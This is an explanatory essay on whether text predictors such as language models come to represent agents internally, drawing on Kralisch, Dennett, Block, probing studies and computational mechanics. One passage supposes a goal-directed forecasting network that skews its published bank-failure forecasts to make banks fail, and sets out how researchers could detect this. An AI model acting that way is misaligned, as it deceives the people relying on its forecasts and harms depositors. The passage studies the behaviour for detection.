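# Whether predictive models of the world develop agent-like internal representations

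## The claim that predicting agents leads a predictor to represent them

A predictor is a system trained to assign probabilities to the next part of a stream of data, such as text, video or the moves of a board game, and judged only on those probabilities. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start out as predictors of text. Animals also predict, but they do other things too.

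Much of what these systems have to predict comes from agents. An agent is a system whose behaviour is well explained by its choosing actions to reach goals, given its beliefs, such as a fox chasing a hare, a chess player, or someone writing a letter. The claim is that a system that becomes good at predicting agents will come to represent them internally, even if nobody designed it to. Something inside it would correspond to what the fox is after or what the chess player has overlooked. Alternatively, the system may rely on surface statistics, which are regularities in observed behaviour that it can use without any variable for a goal or a belief. For example, it might learn only that hares zigzag when foxes are close.

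### Training a predictor

Take a language model. Its developers cut a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Its score is the log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came:

$$\text{loss} = -\log_2 p(\text{next token} \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

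With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits. The loss is one bit if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/2, three bits if it gave 1/8, and zero if it gave 1. Average loss is lowest when the forecast matches the true probability. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast for heads is 0.7, which gives an average loss of about 0.88 bits per toss. A forecast of 0.5 gives a loss of one bit. The difference of 0.12 bits is reducible loss, which a better model could remove. The other 0.88 bits come from the coin's randomness, and no model can remove them.

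The model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations that depend on adjustable numbers called parameters (billions of them, in large models). It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through layers, one after another. Each layer updates every list, drawing on the lists of earlier tokens, and the last layer produces the probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model does the same amount of sequential computation for every token, whether it is predicting a comma or the winning move in a chess game.

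The parameters start out more or less random, and gradient descent improves them. For a batch of text, the training program computes the average loss $L$ and its gradient, which gives for every parameter how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. It then moves all the parameters $\theta$ a small step downhill,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats this a very large number of times. The text already exists when this happens. The model's guess at one token has no effect on which token it meets next, so during this phase it never acts on anything.

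A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Robert Kralisch, a researcher whose argument is set out below, told Will Petillo in *Interview with Robert Kralisch on Simulators* that a base model is not much use to most people because it continues whatever text they give it and is hard to steer. Developers therefore train it further to act as an assistant.

### Selection pressure

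Gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the loss, and the procedure does not specify goals, beliefs or any other internal structure. Selection pressure is the tendency of training to keep internal structure that improves the score. The term also covers evolution, where the score is roughly the number of surviving offspring. In evolution, heritable variants arise regardless of their usefulness, and the ones whose bearers reproduce more become common. Gradient descent instead calculates a direction of improvement for a single network. In both cases, though, the score depends on internal structure only through what the system does, so two networks that give the same probabilities get the same loss, however differently they arrive at them.

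Keeping track of what an agent wants might help a predictor guess the next word. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a short story that a base model completed from an opening they supplied. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, unaware that he has been seeking the same post for months. David gives her a lukewarm reference. A predictor that relies only on common phrases will probably favour "glowing" over "lukewarm", and might give "lukewarm" a probability of 1/64, for a loss of six bits. A predictor that has kept track of David's ambition might give it 1/4, for a loss of two bits. (These numbers are invented.) Training will favour whatever internal structure produces this four-bit reduction on a single word.

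According to Marks and colleagues, completing the story requires modelling the beliefs, intentions and desires of both characters and of the implied author. "Requires" seems too strong for this example. Stories about rivals contain a lot of faint praise, and a predictor that had only learned that association would gain some of the four bits without any model of David. Most of the dispute is about how much such associations can predict, and at what point representing the person becomes more efficient.

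Another difference is that evolution weights errors by their consequences, while log loss weights every token equally. A hare that misjudges the wind gets a little colder, but one that misjudges a fox dies. Under log loss, a wrong guess at the year in a timestamp adds as much to the loss as an equally confident wrong guess at a murderer's name.

### Simulators and simulacra

To generate text with a predictor, one only has to draw a token from its probabilities, append it to the text, and repeat. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling a system used this way a simulator, and the characters and processes that appear in its output simulacra. The distinction is based on an analogy with physics, whose laws apply everywhere and have no aims, although some things that evolve under them, such as foxes, do. Similarly, a base model can continue a story in which Linda and David want incompatible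 things, and it would be odd to conclude that the model wants both.

Here, a *simulator* is a predictor run forward on its own outputs, and a *simulacrum* is a character or process that appears in such a run. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) makes nearly the same distinction, defining the simulator as the base model together with the sampling loop and a suitable user interface. In that account, simulacra exist only while the simulator runs, and at any moment only a tiny fraction of possible simulacra have a probability noticeably above zero.

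The distinction clarifies questions such as "Is the language model an agent?", which may be about the network or about the character it is currently producing. The answer can differ between the two. The distinction also helps explain why, as Kralisch pointed out to Petillo, the quality of a model's responses changes when the user says please and thank you. This is much easier to explain if the model continues a conversation the way similar conversations tend to go than if it is a machine for answering questions. But such observations concern only outputs, so they fit both a network that contains detailed models of people and one that has learned many facts about how polite exchanges go.

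The question matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, because it bears on where a system's goals would be. *Simulators vs Agents* (Petillo, 2025) raises the possibility that a system behaves safely because the characters it simulates are aligned, even if the system itself is not. Bereska and Gavves write that agents may also emerge by accident from the internal processes of a model trained only to predict.

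Assistants in current use are a harder case than base models because their further training scores what they produce. *Persona selection model*, a summary from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, leaves open whether this training gives them goals beyond producing plausible text. It also notes that the scale of such training grew substantially during 2025.

### Kralisch's argument

"How are Simulators and Agents related?", which Kralisch published on the forum LessWrong on 29 April 2024, gives a compact statement of the argument that predictors will come to represent agents. Kralisch has a background in cognitive science and helps to organise the AI Safety Camp, a research programme. He calls the post speculative and "handwavy", and writes of his main suspicion, "I have no idea if this is true". The forum's listing shows six points and no comments, so the post can't be treated as a position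 that a community has tested and adopted. It is useful because it gives reasons why a predictor should devote resources to agents in particular, beyond the general point that good predictors model the world and the world has agents in it.

The suspicion is that agents tend to develop simulators as part of their thinking, and that simulators tend to come up with agents. The argument for the first claim starts with an animal in complicated, changing surroundings. It deals with only a small part of them at a time, and that part can change abruptly, as when a predator turns up. The animal can't store a response to every situation. Kralisch suggests that it works better to load the current scene and apply learned rules to simulate what happens next. These rules come at several levels of abstraction (predators chase prey; thin branches snap when stepped on). They also save storage. A simulator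 can reconstruct a video of a falling apple from little more than the first frame and the strength of gravity. This uses more processing in exchange for less storage, which is worthwhile as long as storage is scarcer.

He adds that an animal has to keep certain things about itself steady to stay alive, and that to regulate them well it needs a causal model of whatever might disturb them. A hare, for example, needs to model foxes as well as the weather, because a fox can kill it.

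The other direction, from simulators to agents, is the one that bears on the claim. Kralisch proposes that many of the predictions that are both most relevant and most difficult for an animal are about other animals. He offers two partial explanations. One is the time pressure of dealing with a system that has a similar "action speed". The other is what he calls the "compact complexity" of agents. For language models he points to different facts: their training text is full of agents acting and of descriptions of agents acting, and features of style lead back to the agents who wrote it. Put as premises, with one step filled in, the argument goes like this:

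1. Selection pressure on an animal's predictions is strongest where the predictions matter for survival and are hard to get right.
2. Many of the predictions that meet both conditions are about other animals.
3. This is partly because other animals act about as fast as the predictor does, which leaves little time to work out what they will do.
4. It is also partly because agents have compact complexity.
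5. Under strong pressure to predict a system, a learner tends to acquire an internal model of that system, and does not stop at a collection of useful cues.
6. Language models are under comparable pressure with regard to agents, because agents fill their training text and wrote it.
7. So predictors, language models included, tend to represent agents internally.

The fifth step is the filled-in one. Kralisch thinks it "sufficiently obvious" that a system with an internal state of mind will draw extra optimisation pressure, which is plausible. He makes the further claim that this pressure leads to a representation of the state of mind, and supports it with the earlier considerations about storage and regulation. Someone who thinks surface statistics can explain much of a predictor's success could accept every other step and reject this claim.

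"Compact complexity" is also ambiguous, because Kralisch does not define it. It could mean that a lot of machinery is hidden inside a small body, which would explain why animals are hard to predict. Or it could mean that complicated behaviour follows from a short description, such as a goal and a few beliefs, which would explain why it is useful to represent them. His sentence calls for the first reading, since he is explaining where the difficulty lies, but the second better supports the conclusion.

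### From animals to text

The argument starts with animals that live among other animals, and only part of it applies to language models. A hare has to predict what a fox will do before the fox reaches it, but a language model in training faces no opponent in real time, and its score does not depend on how long a prediction takes. The model uses the same amount of computation to predict a move from a blitz chess game as a move from a correspondence game whose players took a week over each reply. Any equivalent of time pressure for a text predictor must therefore come from something other than the speed of the agents it predicts.

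Agents are also relevant to a language model for a different reason than a fox is to a hare. The fox is relevant because of what happens to the hare if it predicts wrongly. Log loss does not measure such consequences, so agents can matter to a language model only in proportion to the reducible loss they account for across the training text. That share may well be large, since people wrote most of the text and much of it is about people. But this claim is about the statistics of text, so facts about predators do not support it.

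Kralisch partly acknowledges this difficulty. He distinguishes simulators refined to make the predictions relevant to a particular user, as in an animal, from more general ones, and says he is unsure which kind language models are, or whether the categories fit them at all. He also suggests that language models arguably face more pressure to compress well than any biological system has. If so, the case for language models would have to rest on compactness and on how common agents are in the data. Time pressure would support the case only for animals, unless the limited computation in a forward pass has a similar effect.

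### Modelling an agent and containing one

The other gap is in the conclusion. Kralisch writes in one place that simulators *simulate* agents and in others that they *discover* or *implement* them, and he asks whether we "get agents from simulators", but these are different claims. A chess commentator who writes that Black wants to trade queens has modelled Black's goal without necessarily working out how Black could force the trade or wanting it to happen. Likewise, a network might hold a variable for David's ambition, run a process that plans as David would, or pursue aims of its own through the text it produces, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next.

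The premises, if they hold, support the weaker end of this range. A record of what an agent wants and believes improves forecasts, so selection pressure can favour it. Concluding that the network also contains a planning process requires a further argument, because planning takes computation and the network might reach the same probabilities with less. The claim that a predictor has aims of its own is stronger still, and none of the premises bears on it. Kralisch mentions that a goal-directed reasoner might develop inside a language model and help it predict, but he presents this as an idea he has not thought through. His guess that simulations left to run tend to settle into agent-like patterns concerns what appears in the output.

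## Three senses of "agent-like representation"

The term "agent-like representation" could mean a record of an agent's goals, a process that plans as the agent would, or the predictor's own goals, so each needs a separate name.

In *agent description*, the predictor has internal variables that represent another agent's goals, beliefs or skill, and its predictions depend on them. In *agent emulation*, the predictor internally works out what the modelled agent would do by planning as that agent would, using the agent's beliefs and goals to try out options and compare where they lead. A *goal-directed predictor* chooses its own outputs to bring about some outcome.

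The null case is a predictor that relies only on surface statistics. The closest example is Joseph Weizenbaum's hand-coded imitation psychiatrist, which Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses as an example of a mindless machine that fools people. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The program is two hundred lines long and responds to key words, which it ranks. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so anyone who types that their father is afraid of everybody gets a stock question about fathers. Nothing in the program represents what the father fears or what the patient wants.

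Surface statistics and agent description can produce exactly the same predictions. Take a predictor of chess moves, and let $g$ range over the goals Black might have. By the ordinary rules of probability,

$$p(\text{move} \mid \text{game so far}) = \sum_g p(g \mid \text{game so far})\; p(\text{move} \mid g, \text{game so far}).$$

A predictor with an agent description computes something like the right-hand side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it assigns a probability of 0.8 to Black wanting to trade queens, and that a player with that aim would offer the trade now half the time and any other player a tenth of the time. The probability of the offer is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. A predictor that has learned only that players offer the trade in 42% of positions like this one gives the same answer and has the same log loss. An emulator would use planning to get the probability of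 the offer given the player's aim, and it could also arrive at 0.42.

### Five cases

Three of the cases below are people. They have goals of their own, but the table describes only how they reach a prediction and what they use it for.

| Case | Agent description | Agent emulation | Prediction chosen for its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model | no | no | no |
| Block's lookup table | no | no | no |
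| Commentator who names a player's plan | yes | no | no |
| Player who thinks as the opponent | yes | yes | no |
| Forecaster who makes a forecast come true | not needed | not needed | yes |

A weather model stores the pressure, temperature and wind at many points and uses the laws of physics to calculate how they change. It runs a detailed internal simulation of the weather, but the simulation contains no agents. Running a simulation is therefore not enough for agent emulation, because the simulated thing must also plan.

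Block invented the lookup table. Only finitely many strings of sentences are short enough for someone to type in an hour. Block imagines a large team that goes through them and keeps the ones that read as conversations in which one party always answers sensibly. To make the answers convincing, the team might base them on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator then types C, the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B, C, and so on. Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers thought of all its clever replies beforehand.

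Block wanted to refute the view that the capacity to respond sensibly is enough for intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than in its processing, as Block had claimed. Whichever view is right, the machine answers as Aunt Bertha would without having a variable for anything she believes. The programmers took her opinions into account when they chose which strings to put in, before the conversation started.

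Nobody could build Block's lookup table, since twenty turns with only a thousand possible sentences each would give $10^{60}$ strings to sort. But a language model that has memorised a famous speech or chess game is a lookup table for that stretch of text, so its success there is no evidence that it has modelled the speaker or the players. In another of Block's examples, Jones plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

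A chess commentator who says that Black wants to trade queens has an agent description of Black. She expects Black to offer a trade within a few moves because players with that aim usually do, and she can predict this without doing any planning herself. The encyclopedia entry *Simulation Theory* gives the name "theory theory" to the view that people generally understand each other this way, using a naive psychological theory to infer mental states and predict behaviour.

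The rival view is that people predict others by simulating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* gives the example of a player who mentally switches roles with her opponent. She feeds the opponent's imagined beliefs and goals into her own decision-making and attributes the resulting decision to the opponent. Nichols, Stich, Leslie and Klein, in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, describe this as taking one's decision-making system "off line" and supplying it with pretend beliefs and desires. This is agent emulation. It differs from the next sense because the player only pretends to have the opponent's beliefs and goals, so she can work out how best to beat herself without wanting to.

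The senses do not nest perfectly. A predictor that always ran the same search for a winning chess move would emulate a player without a variable for the player's goal, because winning would be built into the search. It would therefore mispredict the moves of a father who is letting his daughter win.

A forecaster can also be goal-directed with hardly any model of other minds. Suppose she publishes a 90% chance that a bank will fail, hoping to cause a run that makes it fail. She only needs to know that alarming forecasts cause bank runs. If she had published the same figure because it was her honest estimate, and it had caused a run, she would have affected the outcome without choosing the forecast for that purpose.

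The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, sets out a tradition from neuroscience in which a goal is "a prediction the agent works to make true". A creature whose "prediction" is a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The contrast with training a language model is easy to see in symbols:

$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim r}\,[-\log s(x)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q_\pi}\,[-\log g(x)].$$

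The left side describes the training of a base model, which adjusts the model's probabilities $s$ to fit a fixed distribution of human text, $r$. On the right side, the agent adjusts its way of acting, $\pi$, which changes the observations it expects to get, $Q_\pi$. The observations it aims for, given by $g$, stay fixed. Levine's full formula has a second term that rewards gathering information. Without that term, and with the agent's own forecast in place of $g$, the agent would do best by finding a dark, quiet room, where nothing surprising happens.

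### The intentional stance

"Agent" here means roughly what the philosopher of mind Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls an intentional system. He starts from strategies for prediction. In the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its make-up and the laws of physics, as in a weather model. In the design stance, we assume that a thing will do what it was designed to do, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside it.

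The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. One treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, works out what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett's rule of thumb is to ascribe belief in every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and available from its experience. If a hungry fox saw a hare go into a hedge, one would predict that the fox will go to the hedge, because it wants to eat the hare and believes the hare is there.

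Dennett's intentional stance rarely gives precise predictions. It won't predict a politician's exact words, though it may well predict which side she will take. In chess, it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones. It works on people nearly all the time, on most mammals most of the time, and to a limited extent on clams and thermostats. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into second-best paths, and this was a usable guide to protecting a water pump.

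The stance may work on lightning, but Dennett argues that it is not informative about everything. His example is the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but it adds nothing, because everyone already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to match. With people and animals, the stance often gives predictions that we could not practically get any other way.

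### Predicting by goals and finding them inside

For Dennett, being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way, so a system can have beliefs in his sense before anyone has found anything in it that stores them. He separates two empirical claims. The first is that ascribing beliefs and desires picks out a real pattern in behaviour, which he regards as confirmed beyond doubt. The second is that a roughly matching pattern inside the brain produces the pattern in behaviour. He thinks some version of the second claim will probably prove correct, but that the reasons for it are "not overwhelming".

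A chess program can act as if it has a goal that it does not represent. A programmer told Dennett that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because opponents could usually chase that queen around the board, yet the program nowhere represented anything like the goal of bringing the queen out. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, considers where the goal could have been. It might lie in the order in which the program considers its moves. If the program looks at its lowest-rated pieces first, turns to the queen only when it finds nothing good enough, and scores moves in a way that rewards aggression, it will keep reaching the queen too soon, because aggressive moves are hard to make early on. Alternatively, the program's tactics for controlling the centre might be poor, and good opponents might exploit them to force the queen out to protect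 the knights, in which case Cummins remarks that the goal is really the opponent's.

Cummins also distinguishes representing a rule from executing it. A program could execute an instruction to deploy the queen early without representing that rule. In his account, a system knows or believes something only if it has a representation that it can use as a premise in reasoning and revise in light of evidence.

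Behaviour also doesn't settle which goals and beliefs to ascribe. Someone who takes an umbrella may think rain is likely and mind getting wet a little, or think rain is unlikely and mind getting wet a lot. If the decision depends only on the probability of rain multiplied by how much the person minds getting wet, then 0.5 × 2 and 0.1 × 10 lead to the same choice. Levine notes that, in general, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goal and world model. Behaviour reveals more when the goal is known. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt showing that if an agent performs near-optimally under a wide range of changes to its environment, its choices can be used to recover an approximate causal model of the factors that affect its success. But the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent represents that model internally, or in what form.

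Behaviour can still be evidence about internals. Dennett says that his standard severely constrains what can be inside a versatile believer, since almost any rewiring of a simple thermostat would meet it but almost no rewiring of a person would. With a language model, it is easy to confuse using the intentional stance to predict text with using it to describe the network. A reader may predict the model's next sentence by supposing that the character Linda does not know about David's ambition, but only looking inside the network can settle whether it has a variable for her ignorance.

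### Evidence for an agent description

The usual first step is a probe. Researchers run the network on many texts for which they know the answer, say whether the character wants the job, and record the network's activations $h$, the numbers its layers produce along the way. They then fit a small classifier, often just

$$\hat{p}(\text{wants the job}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and check it on texts it has not seen. If it does well, the activations carry information about the character's goal.

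That can be true of a network with no agent description, for several reasons. One is that a powerful enough probe may infer the agent's properties itself. For example, the position of Block's machine in its store of strings determines the whole conversation so far. A powerful enough classifier could therefore infer Aunt Bertha's mood from that position, even though nothing in the machine tracks her mood. Researchers keep probes simple partly to avoid this.

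A probe may also pick up something that merely correlates with the goal. If most of the stories with ambitious characters are about office rivals, a classifier that detects offices will score well. Using texts in which ambition and setting vary independently reduces this problem.

It is harder to rule out information that is present but plays no part in the prediction. Cummins describes a fault-finding program that checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. By then, its state carries the information that the power is fine, and a probe would decode this perfectly, although the program has no variable for it. A failed probe can also mislead, because the network may encode the goal in a form the classifier cannot decode.

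So the second step is an intervention, in which researchers change the activations that the probe reads and check whether the output changes as it would if the character's goal had changed. Levine illustrates the general idea with smoke and fire. Seeing smoke makes it more likely that there is a fire, but making smoke with a machine does not.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) took both steps in a toy world. An imaginary encyclopedia has three types of author in equal numbers. The first type believes one set of statements, the second believes another, and the third believes everything in both. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 unsigned articles of ten statements each. A linear probe on the network's state partway through an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When he set the starting state to the average state for the first type, 89% of the output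 fitted that type.

This is good evidence that the network tracks the type of author and uses it. It is weaker evidence that the network represents beliefs, because an author's beliefs in this toy world are just the pool of statements that the article draws on. Outside the toy world, beliefs combine with goals. If an intervention changes "Linda does not know that David wants the post" to "Linda knows", then a Linda who wants the post should stop asking David for a reference, while a Linda who wants to embarrass him might ask more eagerly. An edit that had the right effect in both cases, and in other stories too, would be much stronger evidence of a represented belief. It would also rule out the lookup table, where moving to another string changes the reply but no single edit changes what Bertha believes across conversations.

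### Evidence for emulation and for goal-directedness

Evidence for agent emulation has to include the steps of planning. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system called PlaNet in which these steps are explicit. PlaNet has learned models of the current state, of how actions change that state, and of reward. To choose an action, it generates many sequences of actions, predicts the states each would lead to, and adds up the predicted reward. PlaNet plans for its own reward, so it does not emulate another agent. An emulator would need parts with similar functions, but with the modelled agent's goals in place of the reward.

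If nobody designed a network to plan, researchers would have to find these parts inside it. Suppose a chess network predicts a knight sacrifice that only makes sense because of a rook move two turns later. Researchers could disrupt the network's representation of the rook move, or replace it with that of a losing move, and see whether the sacrifice becomes less likely. Finding the rook move in the activations with a probe is not enough, because the network may have learned that the two moves tend to occur together. If the network is emulating a particular player, its planning should also follow that player's goals and limits. For a beginner who never looks two turns ahead, the network should not use the later rook move to predict the sacrifice.

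The sign of a goal-directed predictor is that it departs from the best prediction in order to change what comes next. For example, a network running on its own outputs might keep giving too much probability to openings that lead into long, repetitive lists because the lists will be easy to predict, even though this makes its current forecast worse. A departure alone doesn't show that a network is goal-directed, since networks also make ordinary mistakes and developers train assistants to produce something other than the likeliest text.

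Researchers can test whether a network makes a forecast because of its effect by varying that effect. Suppose a network forecasts bank failures, and half of its forecasts are published while the rest are kept secret. An honest forecaster might give different figures in the two conditions, because publication can change the odds. But goal-directedness is a reasonable explanation if the published figures are wrong even after allowing for that, always in the direction that pushes banks towards failure, and the error disappears when nobody will read the forecast. The forecaster in the table is harder to test. If a 5% forecast and a 90% forecast would each be accurate once published, neither is a mistake, and only a consistent preference for one kind over many banks would be evidence of goal-directedness.

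Researchers could also change the link between output and outcome. Levine imagines a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, which keeps the air conditioner running as the room gets colder. Similarly, if pessimistic forecasts began to reassure depositors, a network that merely tended to make such forecasts would keep making them, but one that was trying to make banks fail, and could tell that the link had changed, would switch to optimistic forecasts.

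## What accurate prediction of an agent requires

To predict an agent as well as possible, a predictor needs all past information that bears on what the agent will do, which often includes evidence about the agent's goal. Whether the predictor also needs a variable that represents the goal depends on how much the agent's surroundings vary in the data.

### The lowest possible loss

Suppose that after a history $h$ the next token is $x$ with true probability $p(x \mid h)$, and that a predictor gives it probability $q(x \mid h)$. The predictor's average loss at that point splits into two parts:

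$$-\sum_x p(x \mid h)\log_2 q(x \mid h) \;=\; -\sum_x p(x \mid h)\log_2 p(x \mid h) \;+\; \sum_x p(x \mid h)\log_2 \frac{p(x \mid h)}{q(x \mid h)}.$$

The first sum on the right measures the randomness in the data. The second is the reducible loss, which is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. A predictor therefore reaches the lowest loss only by giving the true probabilities after every history that occurs.

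To see how it could calculate them, assume that the data come from a hidden Markov model. This is a machine with hidden states which, at each step, emits a token and moves to a new state. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the machine, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. An observer sees the tokens but not the states, and the best it can do is to keep a probability for each state. This list of probabilities, $\eta$, is the belief state. If $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, the forecast for the next token and the new belief state after token $x$ arrives are

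$$p(x \mid h) = \eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

The right-hand formula is Bayes' rule. A predictor that starts from the correct initial probabilities and applies the rule at every token computes $p(x \mid h)$ exactly, and so reaches the lowest possible loss. The assumption about the source is mild because, as Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, a hidden Markov model can represent any set of token sequences if it is allowed infinitely many states and statistics that change over time.

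The full belief state can contain more than the predictor needs. If some agents hum under their breath and humming has no effect on anything in the data, the predictor can drop its probabilities for humming. Statisticians call a summary $S(h)$ of the past a sufficient statistic for the future if the rest of the past adds nothing to the forecast:

$$p(\text{future} \mid S(h)) = p(\text{future} \mid h).$$

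Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of physics, defines the coarsest summary of this kind. Two histories belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities to every possible future:

$$h \sim h' \quad\text{if and only if}\quad p(\text{future} \mid h) = p(\text{future} \mid h') \ \text{ for all futures}.$$

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) proved that causal states are sufficient, minimal and unique. The current causal state and the next token together determine the next causal state, so a predictor can update without going back over the history (*Taxonomy of Prediction*, 2025).

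The definition refers to the whole future, although training scores only the next token. An example from Shai and colleagues shows why this matters. A source repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 01 can work out that the random bit comes next, while an observer who sees 10 can't tell whether a fixed 0 or a fixed 1 comes next. Both should give 0 a probability of 1/2. But if a 0 arrives, the observer who saw 01 can be certain that another 0 will follow, and the observer who saw 10 can be certain of a 1. A predictor that had merged the two histories because they gave the same next-token forecast would then lose one bit on a token it could have predicted perfectly.

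The proof applies to predictors that carry forward only an internal state, as recurrent neural networks do. If two histories with different futures led to the same state, the network would make the same forecasts after both, and some would be wrong. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can use what they computed for earlier tokens, so they could in principle recover a distinction between histories when their predictions come to depend on it. Shai and colleagues say the implication for transformers is "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis to test.

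### A walker and two doors

A walker starts in the middle of a long corridor with a red door at the right end and a blue door at the left end. She tosses a fair coin to choose a door. At each step she moves towards that door with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. The predictor sees only her steps.

A predictor that ignores history gives each direction a probability of 1/2 and loses one bit per step. A predictor that somebody has told the goal loses only $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$ bits. Without that help, it has to infer the door. After $r$ steps to the right and $l$ to the left, the odds that she is heading for the red door are

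$$\frac{p(\text{red})}{p(\text{blue})} = \frac{0.9^{\,r} \times 0.1^{\,l}}{0.1^{\,r} \times 0.9^{\,l}} = 9^{\,r-l}.$$

One step to the right makes the red door 90% likely, so the next step is to the right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

| Steps seen | Probability of red door | Probability that next step is right | Expected loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
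| right | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| right, right | 0.988 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| right, right, right | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| right, left | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Over a walk of 100 steps, a predictor that ignores history has a total log loss of 100 bits, and one that knows the door from the start has a total of about 47. Tracking the belief state adds at most one bit to the lower figure, because the identity of the door is only one bit of information. A predictor that infers the goal from behaviour therefore gets nearly all the benefit of knowing it from the start.

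But the predictor can get this benefit without a variable for the door. The odds depend only on $r - l$, the net number of steps to the right, so the predictor can keep this count and learn which forecast goes with each value. Different counts call for different forecasts, so the counts are the causal states of this process. There are infinitely many of them, although the walker herself has only two hidden states, red-bound and blue-bound. (In practice a predictor could merge most of them at little cost, since at four net steps the odds are already above 6,500 to one.)

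As long as the doors stay put, the count and the belief about the goal determine each other exactly, because the count is the base-9 logarithm of the odds. The count is also the walker's distance from the middle of the corridor. All of these descriptions give the same forecasts and therefore the same loss, so the loss can't be used to determine whether the count is really a belief about the goal.

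Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026), in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, trained networks on a similar process. Their walker moves on a square grid and has to reach one of two endpoints, eight squares apart, after exactly 20 steps. The correct forecast averages over the two endpoints, weighted by their probabilities, which depend only on the walker's position and the time elapsed. In the transformers, simple probes could read position and time from the activations after the attention step, where the network draws on earlier tokens. Later layers turned them into next-step probabilities. The representation after attention was nearly the same when the walker had only one endpoint to reach, and the transformers' most legible variables were about where the walker was. Even on this simple task, recurrent networks reached the same lowest loss without isolating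 the coordinates as a separate stage.

### Moving the doors

Now suppose someone swaps the doors after the walker has taken two steps to the right, and both she and the predictor can see the swap. If she was heading for the red door, she will now turn round. Her next step is to the left with probability 0.89. A predictor that stores only the count of steps to the right still gives a left step a probability of 0.11, so its expected loss is 2.9 bits. A predictor that has stored "probably the red door" and can combine this with the door's new position still has an expected loss of 0.50 bits.

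If the doors sometimes swap places in the training data, a model can't reach the lowest loss by only counting steps to the right. It could instead count steps towards the red door minus steps towards the blue door, wherever the doors are. This is still a count, but it is defined relative to the doors, and it is hard to see what it lacks that a variable for the walker's likely goal would have. If the doors never swap in training, the door-based count has no advantage in log loss, although a goal variable may still be the shorter code for what the walker does.

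Records of walks with fixed doors cannot show why a walker goes right. A walker who simply likes going right would produce the same record as one who wants the red door, but she would still go right after the doors were swapped. The plain count would then predict her walk correctly, and the goal variable would not. Even a predictor that gives the true probabilities for every walk with fixed doors may therefore go wrong when the doors move. Causal states, despite their name, do not solve this problem. *Causal blankets* (2020) notes that they are guaranteed to support conclusions about what would happen under different conditions only if the system is fully observed.

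*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far this problem extends under assumptions that favour the observer. The agent makes the decision that is best according to its internal causal model, and this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watches the agent. The observer also sees how well each decision turns out.

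Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The outcome depends on the treatment, the patient's blood pressure and an unobserved factor that puts patients into five equally common types. They construct two causal models that agree on everything observed in training. In both, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Then the AI has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at one level. One model predicts that treatment 1 now works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%, while the other predicts 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0. The models differ only in what they predict for patients whose blood pressure would otherwise have been at the other level, and no such patient in the training data had their blood pressure changed. An observer with unlimited records would not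 know which model the AI had, and so could not predict its choice.

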